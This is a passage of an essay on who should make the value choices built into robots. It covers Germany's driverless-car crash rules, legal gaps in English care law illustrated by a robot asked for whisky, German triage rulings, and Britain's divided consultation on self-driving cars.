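There are better reasons for treating cars differently. A missile would almost certainly have killed everyone on board, but a car's software usually compares risks of injury, many of which never lead to a death. A minister would also have had to give the order to fire at a particular aircraft, while no official decides anything when a car swerves. But neither reason helps much in the case where the choice matters most, when a car is about to kill one person for certain in order to spare three.

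### What parliament must decide for itself

A second constitutional doctrine, the *Wesentlichkeitstheorie* or essential-matters doctrine, governs who makes a rule. The Federal Constitutional Court developed it largely in the 1970s. Parliament must itself decide questions that are essential to people's basic rights and may not leave them to ministers or agencies. A related provision, Article 80 of the constitution, lets parliament authorise a minister to make binding regulations only if the statute fixes the content, purpose and extent of the power.

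The court applied the doctrine to a new technology in 1978, in a case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. It held that parliament had to decide whether to allow nuclear power at all, but that a statute could leave safety standards to the changing state of science and technology.

The doctrine gives the legitimacy argument some support from within a legal system. If a dilemma crash involves anyone's right to life, a ministry shouldn't settle it alone, and a ministry-appointed commission certainly shouldn't. But the doctrine leaves much room for dispute, since somebody has to judge which parts of a rule are essential and which are technical detail.

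### Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act

In March 2021 the government put a bill to parliament, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which added several sections to the Road Traffic Act. They cover driverless vehicles, such as shuttle buses and delivery vans, in areas the authorities have approved. The government didn't expect private citizens to keep such vehicles in the foreseeable future.

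Section 1e(2) lists what the technology in these vehicles must be able to do. Under number 2, it must obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers, and it must include an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

- **(a)** The system is "designed to avoid and reduce harm" (*auf Schadensvermeidung und Schadensreduzierung ausgelegt*).
- **(b)** If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system takes account of how important each interest is, and the protection of human life has the highest priority.
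- **(c)** If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system provides for "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (*keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale*).

A "legal interest" is anything the law protects, such as life, health or property. Under requirement (b), a car must therefore hit a parked van rather than a person. The requirement explicitly ranks only human life, whereas guideline 7 put every personal injury above damage to property. If a car must either break someone's leg or wreck a tram, the leg takes priority only by inference from the general phrase about importance.

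Requirement (c) uses the German word for endangering people, *Gefährdung*, not harming them. It seems to cover risks as well as certain deaths, so a maker couldn't avoid it by arguing that the older pedestrian had only a 30 percent chance of dying.

Numbers 3 to 5 of the same list cover a different conflict, in which a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The car must bring itself into a safe state, usually by stopping, and suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may be far away. The supervisor decides whether to allow it, but the car must not carry out any manoeuvre that would endanger somebody. Parliament settled this conflict by naming who decides, within limits, but it couldn't do the same for dilemma crashes because no supervisor could respond in the half second before impact.

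Legislators changed some of the government's text. The Bundesrat (2021), the chamber that represents the German states, printed amendments that require manufacturers to equip vehicles so that their keepers can store the data the law demands. The definition of the safe state also changed. In the bill, its purpose was to give the greatest possible safety to other road users and third parties, and the definition that Kriebitz and colleagues quote from the act also includes the people in the vehicle. But the three crash requirements passed essentially as the government had written them.

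### From guideline to binding rule

A year later the transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr) added a delegated rule, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which took effect on 1 July 2022. The table compares it with the guidelines and the statute.

| Question | Guidelines, 2017 | Section 1e(2), 2021 | Ministry's regulation, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
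| People or property and animals? | People first | Human life has the highest priority | Applies the statute |
| Personal features? | No distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution | No weighting by "personal characteristics" | Applies the statute |
| Offsetting victims? | Prohibited | No express rule | No express rule |
| Reducing the number of injuries? | "May be justifiable" | General duty to reduce harm, no mention of numbers | No express rule |
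| People in the car or outside it? | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | No express rule | People outside may not rank below occupants |

The statute made the two least disputed guidelines binding and left out both halves of the commission's awkward position on numbers. Despite a warning in guideline 8, Parliament also required every car to carry a system for accidents in which lives are at stake. The commission had doubted that anyone could program such decisions in an ethically unquestionable way. A legislature could reasonably reply that the cars will do something in these accidents whether or not the law requires such a system.

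The regulation explains how a car must apply section 1e(2). The car must detect other road users, bystanders, animals and objects, predict how they will move, weigh the risks to every legal interest affected, and then brake or swerve accordingly. For these predictions, it must assume that a moving vehicle can slow down by at most 10 metres per second squared. A law of 12 May 2026 amended parts of the regulation, but the amended text from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr still refers manufacturers to section 1e(2), number 2, for this weighing of risks.

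### The ministry's rule about passengers

The regulation's most important addition covers situations in which a car can remove a danger to its occupants' lives only by endangering someone else's life. In these situations, protecting people outside the car must not rank below protecting its occupants. The provision is nicknamed the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. An EU regulation of August 2022 contains a very similar provision.

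On the smooth version of the ethical knob, this would bar a maker from giving the passenger a weight x above 0.5. The maker could still treat both lives equally or give more weight to the person outside.

In the tunnel case, German law excludes two of the reasons people gave for their answers. The car may not favor the child for being a child or the passenger for being the passenger. The choice is then between one life and another. The maker could let the car choose at random or always protect the person outside, and neither the statute nor the regulation clearly favors either option. The commission's report does not settle the choice either, since it rejects any duty on a driver to sacrifice himself but also forbids those involved in creating the risk to sacrifice those who aren't.

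Bonnefon and colleagues found that people were reluctant to buy cars that might sacrifice them. The Mercedes rule could discourage private buyers in the same way, but this matters less for now because transport companies will buy most of these vehicles. Passengers on a driverless shuttle probably won't ask about its crash settings, just as they don't ask about its brakes.

It is debatable whether a ministry should have made this rule. Ranking a passenger's life against a pedestrian's looks essential to the right to life if anything does, so under the essential-matters doctrine one would expect the statute to settle it. The ministry could reply that parliament had already put human life first and banned one kind of unequal treatment, and that the regulation only extends the same idea of equality to the people in the car. The Bundesrat also had to consent to the regulation, but its members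 belong to the state governments. The Bundestag, whose members voters elect directly, never voted on the rule.

The regulation also allows the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves vehicles, to exempt test vehicles from section 1e, and so from parliament's crash rules, for the length of a trial on public roads. A qualified supervisor must be present to monitor the vehicle and be able to take control of it.

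### Age, jaywalkers and numbers

Kriebitz and colleagues examined the act soon after it passed. They found it less detailed about unavoidable crashes than the commission's guidelines and identified three open questions.

The first concerns the meaning of "personal characteristics", which the provision on crashes doesn't define. Age and gender surely count, since they appear in guideline 9. It's less clear whether a motorcyclist's helmet counts. It gives the car information about her and changes her chance of survival, but it isn't part of her body.

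This gap could bring requirement (c) into conflict with requirement (a). An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact, so a car that tries to minimize harm would hit the younger person, which requires weighing them by age or physical constitution. The ban presumably takes precedence because it is the more specific rule, but then the car will sometimes cause a death it could have avoided. A car may surely still use age to predict movement, for example by slowing down near a small child because children run into the road, without treating her life as worth more than anyone else's.

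If a car must hit either a jaywalker or someone who is obeying the rules, the act doesn't settle whether it may choose to hit the jaywalker. Kriebitz and colleagues doubt that obeying the law is a personal characteristic like ethnicity or age. The features that the commission listed are mostly lasting ones, whereas jaywalking is a brief act. On that reading, a maker could program cars to prefer hitting jaywalkers. Most respondents to the 2014 motorcyclist poll rejected always choosing people who break traffic laws, but a small poll of robotics readers doesn't help interpret a German statute.

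The open question about numbers is the most serious, because it can arise even when nobody's death is certain. Suppose a car can swerve left, which gives each of three people a 20 percent risk of death, or right, which gives one person a 50 percent risk. Swerving left causes 0.6 deaths on average (3 × 0.2) and swerving right causes 0.5. Two makers could choose differently here and both claim to follow section 1e(2). A maker who reads the duty to reduce harm as a duty to minimise expected deaths will send the car right. Another may refuse to add up risks across different people, because that looks like offsetting. It might instead minimise the highest risk that any one person faces and send the car left, where that risk is 20 percent rather than 50.

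Kriebitz and colleagues find it plausible that the act follows the constitutional court and the commission in rejecting the offsetting of lives, but they think developers and users need a clear statement. The wording can also support the opposite view, because the government copied only the first of two consecutive bans in Guideline 9 and may have left the second out on purpose. Or it may have thought the second ban unnecessary because the constitution already contained it. Lütge's own statements show how open the question is. In 2017 he thought reducing the number of casualties was justifiable, and in 2022 he was one of Kriebitz's co-authors.

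The same paper argues that companies shouldn't fill this gap, because they lack the moral legitimacy when ethics gives no clear answer. It also says that it would be unconstitutional for companies to legislate such preferences. It expects legislators and courts to clarify the act, and sees no great urgency while the vehicles run only in limited areas. The government had planned to evaluate the new rules after the end of 2023. The ministry's 2022 regulation answered none of the paper's three questions, though it did answer a fourth, about passengers.

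### How much of this did the voters decide?

Citizens had an equal say in the final vote on these rules, but other people had already fixed much of the content. This limits the legitimacy argument, which holds that a carmaker should follow the rules because citizens had an equal say in making them. Fourteen experts wrote the guidelines, the government selected from them, and the bill reached the Bundestag with a note that there was no alternative to legislating, because waiting would endanger Germany's lead in the technology.

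Legislators often adopt other people's proposals, and this needn't make a law less legitimate. For Waldron, legitimacy depends on who has the last word. The Bundestag could have deleted requirement (c) or added a rule about jaywalkers, and the next Bundestag still can. The commission could never have bound Volkswagen on its own, even though Volkswagen's head of research sat on it. Still, an equal say counts for less if representatives only approve a text that others have agreed. The changes to the data rules suggest that members of the Bundestag did read the bill critically, at least where they had views of their own.

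The constitutional court's influence is harder to reconcile with the argument. If the 2006 judgment applies to cars, no majority in parliament could order a car to kill one person to save three. Parliament couldn't even amend the constitution to allow it, because the constitution protects the principle of human dignity from amendment. Christiano could accept this, since he thinks a democratic decision has no authority over people's core rights. Waldron would probably object that judges have settled a question on which reasonable people disagree, and the commission described the judgment as controversial. Either way, the judges' view of what dignity requires would make the ban on offsetting binding, whatever voters think.

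The German rules also apply regardless of opinion polls. In the Moral Machine, a very large online survey about dilemma crashes, people tended to prefer saving the young. A manufacturer who programmed that preference into a car for German roads would break the law. The legitimacy argument supports this result, because survey respondents have no right to impose their preferences on others. But here the law overrides what looks like a majority rather than settling an even split.

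People were divided over whether a car should take the number of lives at stake into account. The commission couldn't agree on this after months of discussion, and the statute contains no clear rule on it. Germany made law of the points its experts agreed on and left open the one that split them, although an even split was supposed to be the reason for going to parliament. The government may have had good reasons for this. A bill based on counting lives might have ended up before the constitutional court, and one that expressly forbade counting would have required cars to let more people die.

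In the meantime, the maker still has to program how the car responds to an unavoidable crash. It must declare that the vehicle meets the legal requirements, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority checks this before granting approval. The agency can also demand access to the vehicle's software and algorithms. An official could find out whether a car would swerve towards one person to spare three, but she would have no clear rule for approving or rejecting that behaviour.

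## When the law is silent

The law is silent when no legal rule settles which of two behaviours a robot should show. This can happen with or without a statute on the subject. Germany has a statute that covers crash software in cars, but an official reviewing the software can't tell from it whether the number of victims counts. A company that builds care robots in England has no statute on robots and alcohol to consult. The legitimacy argument doesn't help in either case, because it applies only where enacted law requires something.

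### Permission, delegation and vague words

Sometimes the law permits both behaviours. If Emma asks a visiting friend for a whisky, English law allows him to pour it or refuse.

A legislature can also leave the choice to a person. German law, for example, lets a supervisor decide whether a driverless car may break a traffic rule. A car that waits for the supervisor's decision is following the law, even though the law doesn't set the answer in advance.

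In other cases a rule exists, but its words are too vague to decide the matter. Germany's ban on weighing lives by "personal characteristics" may or may not cover a motorcyclist's helmet. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the "open texture" of rules. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a family car, but fluent English speakers can disagree about roller skates or an electric toy car.

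Hart didn't think better drafting could remove the problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes his two reasons, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". Drafters can't foresee every case, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from the park wanted peace and quiet, but may never have considered whether quiet matters more than a child's fun. A parliament that forbade carers to supply alcohol against medical advice might not have considered whether a robot is a carer, or whether carrying over a bottle of whisky that Emma already owns counts as supplying it.

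Hart's former student Joseph Raz defined legal gaps more narrowly. In a 1979 essay, *Legal Reasons, Sources, and Gaps*, he argued that the law has a gap when its sources are vague, or when they conflict and nothing ranks them. The absence of any law on a subject does not by itself create a gap. If no rule forbids bringing Emma a drink, the law permits it, and a judge can decide the question on that basis.

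### Whatever is not forbidden

Raz's point suggests a quick reply to the worry about silence. People may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so the law covers every case.

An English court relied on this principle in 1979. The police had tapped the telephone of James Malone, an antiques dealer, and he lost his case because the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, found nothing in English law that forbade it. The principle gave Megarry an answer, but one that favoured whoever controlled the equipment. Five years later the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had breached Malone's right to private life, partly because its law on tapping was unclear, and Parliament passed a statute in 1985.

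The same is likely to happen with robots. If the law forbids neither pouring nor declining, the principle permits both. The maker's lawyer can then tell the engineers that neither version will break the law, but the engineers still have to choose which one to build. Raz was describing what the law permits, and his account is compatible with the law not settling what the robot should do.

### Emma's drink in English law

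Suppose Emma lives in England and owns her robot. She understands her doctor's advice, can weigh it, and has decided to drink anyway. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, other people must assume that an adult has the capacity to make a particular decision unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise.

An English judge applied these principles in 2020 to a 52-year-old man known as PB. He had brain damage from alcohol and had been homeless, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020). The local authority housed him under a care plan meant to stop him drinking. Laura Wares writes in *Local Government Lawyer* that during a trial period he could drink limited amounts, but he sometimes went out, came back drunk and abused his carers. The authority argued that he lacked capacity to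 decide where he lived and what care he received. Mr Justice Hayden disagreed, according to *Misguided paternalism has no place in the Court of Protection*, a law firm's note on the case. He advised in *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* that the wish to protect vulnerable people, even from potentially catastrophic decisions, must never override their right to decide when they have capacity.

This comes close to Emma's situation, but the court was deciding whether PB could make his own choices about his care, and it didn't order anybody to pour him a drink. A right to make unwise decisions protects a person from interference without entitling her to help, just as a patient may refuse an operation but can't insist on one that her surgeon thinks harmful. The difference hardly matters to most drinkers, because they can get their own drinks. Emma is too frail to, so when her robot declines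 she goes without, as she would if somebody had locked the bottle away. The Act counts against a robot that restrains her, but the robot may still either pour the drink or politely decline.

If a care company supplies the robot as part of its service, regulations from 2014 impose further duties. The company must provide care safely, do what is reasonably practicable to reduce risks to Emma's health, and provide care that reflects her preferences. A manager could cite the duty about risk in favour of declining and the duty about preferences in favour of pouring. The regulations don't rank these two duties for a case like this, so it is probably a gap in Raz's sense. An inspector might well accept either practice if the company had discussed it with Emma and recorded its reasons.

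It is also unclear who these duties apply to. Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that the Act applies to everyone involved in the care and treatment of people aged 16 and over. Age UK's *One Minute Guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* adds that all professionals have a duty to comply with the Act's Code of Practice. This surely includes the carer who sets up the robot in Emma's kitchen, but it is much less clear that it includes an engineer who chose the default two years earlier and has never met her.

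Product liability concerns the maker more directly. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving the maker was at fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. If Emma drinks the whisky, falls and breaks her hip, her lawyer might argue that nobody expects a care robot to bring spirits to an alcoholic. The maker would reply that people expect a robot to do as its owner asks. In an evenly divided country, neither side could appeal to a shared expectation. The judge would have to decide what people are *entitled* to expect, which is close to making the original value choice.

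Makers who fear such a claim probably prefer a robot that refuses, since one that brings nothing looks safer. But a heavily dependent drinker who stops suddenly can have seizures, so refusing is also risky. The 1987 Act only determines who pays after an injury, not what the robot must do.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, judged the 1987 Act no longer fit for purpose, partly because of AI, in the terms of reference for its review, *Product Liability* (2025). Its later paper, *Product liability*, sets out provisional proposals, open for consultation from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. They would extend the definition of a product to software and AI systems and give courts a clearer framework for identifying a defect. A claimant could also benefit from a presumption of defect, which the maker could rebut. These changes would make it easier to sue over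 Emma's hip, but none of the key proposals ranks a user's wishes against her health. The Commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027.

### If Emma lacks capacity, or a hospital owns the robot

The law is more demanding if Emma can't understand or weigh up the decision. Anyone who then decides for her must act in her best interests, considering her wishes and feelings, including those from before she lost capacity, and whether a less restrictive option would do. The result needn't be a ban, because a small sherry before dinner may be in the best interests of a woman who has enjoyed one for forty years. But the choice now belongs to a person who knows her, and letting a robot apply its factory setting without anyone making that decision would be hard to reconcile with the Act.

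The robot would struggle to know which rule applies. It would have to presume that Emma has capacity, but drunkenness may cause a temporary loss of capacity. She could be entitled to make her own unwise decision at six o'clock and be unable to make it by ten. She is also dependent on alcohol, and *Alcohol and capacity* (Harrop-Griffiths, 2020) lists among the questions in PB's case whether such dependence is itself an impairment of the mind or brain under the Act. If a judge needed medical evidence and a hearing to assess PB's capacity, a kitchen robot can't be expected to assess Emma's from a few slurred words.

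An instruction that Emma gave that morning, while sober, would be evidence of what she wanted, but it wouldn't be binding, because the Act gives binding force to advance refusals of medical treatment and whisky isn't treatment. Formal safeguards are also reserved for larger matters than a nightly drink. East Sussex County Council's *Factsheet* explains that an independent advocate must take part when the decision is about serious medical treatment or a long stay in a hospital or care home and the person has no family or friends to represent her.

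Now suppose that Emma has capacity, but a public hospital owns the robot and lends it to her after a stroke. She has the same right to drink as before, but the hospital has no general duty to let its equipment fetch alcohol. A public body needs legal authority for what it does, so the hospital can't rely on the principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Its broad powers to provide care would probably let it set the robot either to fetch alcohol or to refuse. It must also use those powers reasonably and respect her private life, so a blanket ban in patients' own homes would be easier to challenge than a ban on the ward. Within those limits the hospital decides, so ownership, the point on which the care robot poll split, matters a great deal in English law to who controls the robot.

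If she lacks capacity and the hospital owns the robot, hospital staff must act in her best interests when they decide about her drinking. They can still choose to bring the sherry themselves rather than use the robot.

### Following the law with either robot

*Responsible domestic robotics* (Urquhart, Reedman-Flint and Leesakul, 2019) quotes a British guideline that designers should make robots comply with existing law as far as practicable. When Emma has capacity, a maker could follow this guideline with a robot that pours or one that declines. The guideline therefore leaves the choice to the maker, or to the owner if the maker provides a setting. The paper also quotes Jason Millar, the ethicist behind the tunnel problem, who thinks society ought to regard engineers as "de facto policymakers".

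Technical standards don't fill the gaps in the law either. Van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Service Robots*, studied robots for public services in Brussels and found both the European machinery rules and the related international standards somewhat vague. The 2014 standard for personal care robots covers snow, slopes and steps, but not unspoken social norms.

When the law is silent, the legitimacy argument doesn't favor either pouring or declining. No procedure that gives everyone an equal say has produced an answer, so both actions lack legitimacy, yet the robot has to do one of them.

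A defender might answer that Parliament's silence is a decision to let adults drink at home without making anyone serve them. That is plausible for human carers, whom legislators had in mind. But the members who voted on mental capacity in 2005 probably didn't consider a robot that a frail woman depends on to reach her own cupboard. One reason not to force a carer to pour a drink is that the carer may have a conscientious objection. A robot has no conscience, and its maker's objection to a drink in a stranger's house deserves less weight than a carer's. This is a decent argument that Parliament should require the robot to obey, but it isn't evidence that Parliament has already done so.

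### Borrowing the methods of judges

Judges must decide a case even when no statute covers it, so they look for general principles and similar earlier cases. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could borrow these methods when their instructions don't cover a situation, and mention work on giving systems collections of past decisions to reason from. Caputo goes further and compares AI models to judges. A model extends a pattern from its training data the way a judge extends one from precedents. When several extensions fit equally well, both need some value to choose between them.

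The decision Emma's robot made would depend largely on which earlier cases it treated as similar. PB's case favours pouring, if declining counts as the misguided paternalism that Hayden criticised. A robot that compared itself to a barman would pour until Emma was drunk and then stop, because English licensing law makes it an offence to knowingly sell alcohol to a drunk person in a pub. If it compared itself to a nurse, it might give more weight to the doctor's advice. All of these comparisons are reasonable, and people's choice among them will usually depend on whether they already thought the robot should pour.

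The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges could do better than this and should look for the principles that best justify the law as a whole. In his view, even hard cases normally have a right answer. But Caputo notes that Dworkin himself described an English case in which several rules were consistent with the precedents. A mother had suffered shock after seeing her injured family in hospital, and the court had to decide whether the careless driver owed her compensation. Even if a right answer exists, people who disagree about Emma can disagree about which principle best justifies the law on care, so Waldron's question of who should settle it remains.

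Kolt and colleagues think that today's AI systems can't yet make the complex moral judgments that this kind of reasoning needs, though they expect improvement. Greater skill would answer only part of the objection, because nobody has appointed Emma's robot, whereas a judge holds a public office, gives reasons that anyone can read, and can be overruled by a higher court or by Parliament. Kolt and colleagues also list, among the design decisions, whether a system should stick closely to the law's text or look to its purpose. A maker who chose to look to purpose, and then picked the precedents, would have a good deal of influence over who gets a drink.

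The methods are more promising when the law has already settled most of the question. If a statute required care robots to obey "reasonable requests", a system that consulted past rulings on the phrase would probably do better than one that guessed. The maker could publish its interpretations, and a regulator could correct them. The robot would then be working out the details of a choice that legislators had made.

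### A default for silent cases

A legislature could instead pass one rule for every case it failed to foresee. Switzerland's civil code has had such a rule for judges since 1912. If neither statute nor custom covers a case, the judge applies the rule she would make if she were a legislator. The same rule for robot makers would let them act as legislators, so a default for machines has to be more specific.

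Parliament might pass a law requiring a care robot, when no other rule applies, to do what the adult in its care asks, as long as she has mental capacity and the request endangers nobody else. Emma would get her whisky and Jack his junk food. Those who wanted the robot to refuse would be overruled by a law made by legislators whom voters can remove. Waldron thinks a legislature may vote on general rules of this kind.

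The default's generality is also a weakness. Legislators who vote for it can't know most of the cases it will decide, so the voters' equal say weakens the further a case is from anything they discussed. The rule gives no answer in the tunnel, where any choice endangers somebody, or in a ward where two patients ask for the same robot at once. It also has an open texture of its own, since somebody will argue that Emma's whisky affects other people if her daughter has to clean up after her.

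### A duty to legislate

The remaining reply is that a legislature shouldn't be free to stay silent. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled during the pandemic that the legislature had a duty to legislate. The case was about triage, which means deciding which patients get treatment when there isn't enough for all.

Nine people, most of them severely disabled, complained that no statute protected them if intensive care ran short. On 16 December 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court agreed that the legislature had breached the constitution's ban on disadvantaging people because of disability. *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021), the court's press release, notes that the professional recommendations available to doctors weren't legally binding. These recommendations also treated frailty and other serious conditions as signs of a poor prognosis, which could lead a doctor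 to underestimate a disabled patient's chances.

The judges left the missing rule to the legislature, which could choose between criteria for allocating beds, procedures such as a second doctor's opinion, and better training. This fits the legitimacy argument rather well, because a court that only orders a parliament to decide leaves the content to elected members.

But such a duty would cover few of the value choices robots face. The court held that it arises only in certain situations, such as when disabled people face a risk to their lives that they can't guard against themselves. It might apply to a hospital robot's choice between two patients, but almost certainly not to a robot's refusal to pour sherry. English courts can't order Parliament to legislate at all.

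Within a year, the German legislature added a section on this to the Infection Protection Act. Under the section, described in the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and not disability, age or frailty. Two experienced doctors normally had to agree. Doctors couldn't take a bed or ventilator from one patient to give it to another. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, argued that this ban made the other rules practically irrelevant. When every bed is full, the patients who arrived first keep their beds, even if a later patient has a better chance of survival.

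Doctors challenged the section, and in September 2025 the same court declared it void, with two of eight judges dissenting. It found that the section restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it, because the constitution left the subject to the states. The court therefore never ruled on whether the criteria were acceptable. A critic on Verfassungsblog complained that the court had first blamed "the legislator" for doing nothing, and four years later told the federal parliament that it had no power to legislate on the subject.

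The duty from 2021 still stands, but sixteen state parliaments now have to work out how to meet it. The federal and state commissioners for people with disabilities called for uniform rules in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025). Deutschlandfunk's *Überleben eines Menschen darf nicht vom Wohnort abhängen* (2025) reports their argument that survival must not depend on where a person lives. In Berlin, a Green member of the state parliament asked what the government planned to do. The government answered that the states were still discussing whether and how to act together (Wahlen, 2025, *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*). She also asked which guidelines would apply if beds ran short in the meantime. The government named no guidelines and said that Berlin had no shortage at present.

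## Law arrives late: Britain's split consultation on self-driving cars

Even a legislature that wants to fill a gap in the law needs time, and makers keep designing and selling robots in the meantime. Legal lag is the time between when a new machine raises a question and when the law settles it. Britain's law on self-driving cars is a well-documented example. In November 2018, two official law reform bodies asked whether such a car may ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians. The replies were divided, and the government doesn't expect the full set of rules to be in place before the second half of 2027.

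### How law falls behind

Sometimes there is no rule yet, as with care robots and alcohol in England. In other cases a rule exists but was written for humans. Under police guidelines, a British driver can usually exceed a speed limit by 10 percent plus 2 mph before risking a penalty, which means 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The margin allows for imprecise equipment and lets the police concentrate on serious offenders. People drift into it without thinking, but a manufacturer would have to program a car to use it, and nobody wrote the guidelines with that in mind. A rule can also apply to a machine while the police have no way to enforce it, as happened with driverless taxis in California.

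Legislating sooner has a drawback too. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. In 2018 nobody could observe how often a driverless car would block an ambulance on a British street. That will be easy to measure once thousands of these cars are in use, but by then taxi firms will have bought their fleets and councils may have redesigned junctions around the cars.

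Collingridge's dilemma is about missing facts, whereas people disagree about a value choice even when they have the same facts. Most real questions about robots involve both problems. People can learn from experience how often a car on the pavement hits somebody, but not how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable for the sake of a patient in an ambulance.

### Mounting the pavement

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked 46 questions in their first consultation paper on self-driving vehicles. They used driving on pavements, speeding and edging through pedestrians as examples of the wider question of when a car should be allowed, or even required, to depart from the rules of the road. *Automated Vehicles* (2019), the commissions' full analysis of the replies, counts 178 responses. Carmakers and developers, lawyers, transport consultancies and private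 individuals each sent 15 to 18 percent of them.

Among the 178 respondents, 124 answered the question about pavements. Of these, 70 (56 percent) expressly accepted that a car could mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass, 64 (52 percent) accepted it to avoid a collision, and 46 (37 percent) accepted it to keep traffic moving. The 70 who accepted it for emergency vehicles were 39 percent of all respondents. Respondents chose to write in, so the figures are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

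Supporters mostly argued that a self-driving car should have the same options as a human driver. Burges Salmon, a law firm, pointed out that road traffic law often excuses a driver who had "reasonable cause", and that applying this simple phrase involves some very complicated decisions. A manufacturer would have to work out beforehand what the phrase covers.

Part of the opposition rested on factual claims that tests could largely settle. Transport Systems Catapult, a technology centre, expected that swerving would very rarely be the best response in areas with a 30 mph limit, and warned that the car's sensors might fail to detect somebody coming out of a garden. Another respondent thought that hitting the kerb would burst a tyre. Other objections were matters of principle that no test could settle. The road safety charity Brake held that pavements are for people and roads are for traffic,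 and one individual argued that drivers' convenience should never make pedestrians worry about cars hopping onto the pavement.

Some responses also pointed to a possible compromise that the near-even figures don't show. Brake rejected all sudden manoeuvres onto the pavement, but it would let a car mount the pavement at low speed for an emergency vehicle if the maker had shown that the car could do so safely. The trade association for bus and coach operators suggested a maximum of about 5 km/h. A rule that let cars move slowly onto the pavement but banned swerving might have won support from many people on both sides.

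### Speeding and edging forward

On speeding, 123 people and organisations replied. About 60 opposed any exception, and a similar number favoured some. No one wanted cars to go far above the limit on ordinary roads. Supporters thought a car might need to exceed the limit briefly to avoid a collision, or to avoid braking sharply where a lower limit begins. Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, added that differences in speed between vehicles can cause crashes.

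Opponents replied that higher speeds leave less time to react and make any impact worse. The transport academic Phil Goodwin called it a "folk myth" that speeding can make overtaking safer. He also thought the police margin exists because of inaccurate speedometers and short lapses of attention, neither of which excuses a self-driving car. Transport Systems Catapult feared that manufacturers would compete to use the whole margin, making 35 mph the real limit in a 30 mph zone.

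The RAC, a motoring organisation, had asked 2,201 members of its opinion panel the same question, and most would let self-driving cars use the margin. The share was 68 percent when the purpose was to keep traffic flowing, 75 percent to avoid sharp braking and 85 percent for safety. The commissions concluded that speed limits divide society, but the two sets of figures suggest that much of the division is between motorists and the groups that represent pedestrians, cyclists and crash victims. A vote that followed the RAC panel would overrule many of the people a speeding car is most likely to injure.

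The commissions asked more bluntly whether a car could ever edge through pedestrians so that someone who didn't move faced some chance of injury. Of 125 respondents, about 60 were strongly against and about 30 made a case for it, usually with conditions. In their overview, the commissions call the opponents a majority, although 60 is slightly under half.

Charles Fox, who studies how self-driving cars and pedestrians interact, used game theory to argue that a car must be able to make a credible threat. Suppose a pedestrian gains g by stepping out in front of the car, loses L if she is injured, and has a probability p of being injured. If she considers only her own gains and losses, she steps out whenever g is greater than p × L. When p is zero, she always steps out, and so does everyone behind her, so the car never moves. If an injury is 10,000 times as bad as a short wait, she waits whenever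 p is above 1 in 10,000. Fox therefore thought the car would very rarely have to carry out the threat.

But a threat only works on people who notice it and can get out of the way. Respondents worried that blind and deaf pedestrians and wheelchair users would face the same danger without being able to respond to it. Fox's argument doesn't strictly require injuries, since he allowed that the car could impose some other penalty. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, suggested increasingly insistent alarms or spraying water ahead of the vehicle, partly to provoke debate. It also distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately touching them.

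When the commissions asked whether developers should have to publish their ethics policies, many respondents replied that the government should set the policy itself, because the subject was too important to leave to private companies. The car dealers' association preferred to let buyers choose between manufacturers. FiveAI, a developer, wanted the government to set high-level principles that reflect public values. This gives the legitimacy argument some unexpected support, because FiveAI was asking the government to take over decisions it could otherwise have made itself.

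### From a split to a standard

The commissions didn't try to settle the three questions. In June 2019 they concluded that a digital highway code with precise rules for every situation "is not possible", because nobody can foresee them all. They suggested a forum in which developers and regulators, under an independent chair, would discuss how existing rules apply to self-driving cars, including when a car might cross a white line or mount a pavement. The forum would report to the public and to interest groups.

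The commissions had asked about three particular cases, and Parliament could have ruled on these even though nobody can write a rule for every case. It could, for example, have banned self-driving cars from exceeding the speed limit. The argument for waiting is that an early rule might have been a bad one. The carmakers' association expected that emergency vehicles would eventually warn cars by radio long before they arrived, so cars would not need to climb the kerb to let them pass. A detailed rule written in 2019 might have forced carmakers to develop a manoeuvre that nobody needed.

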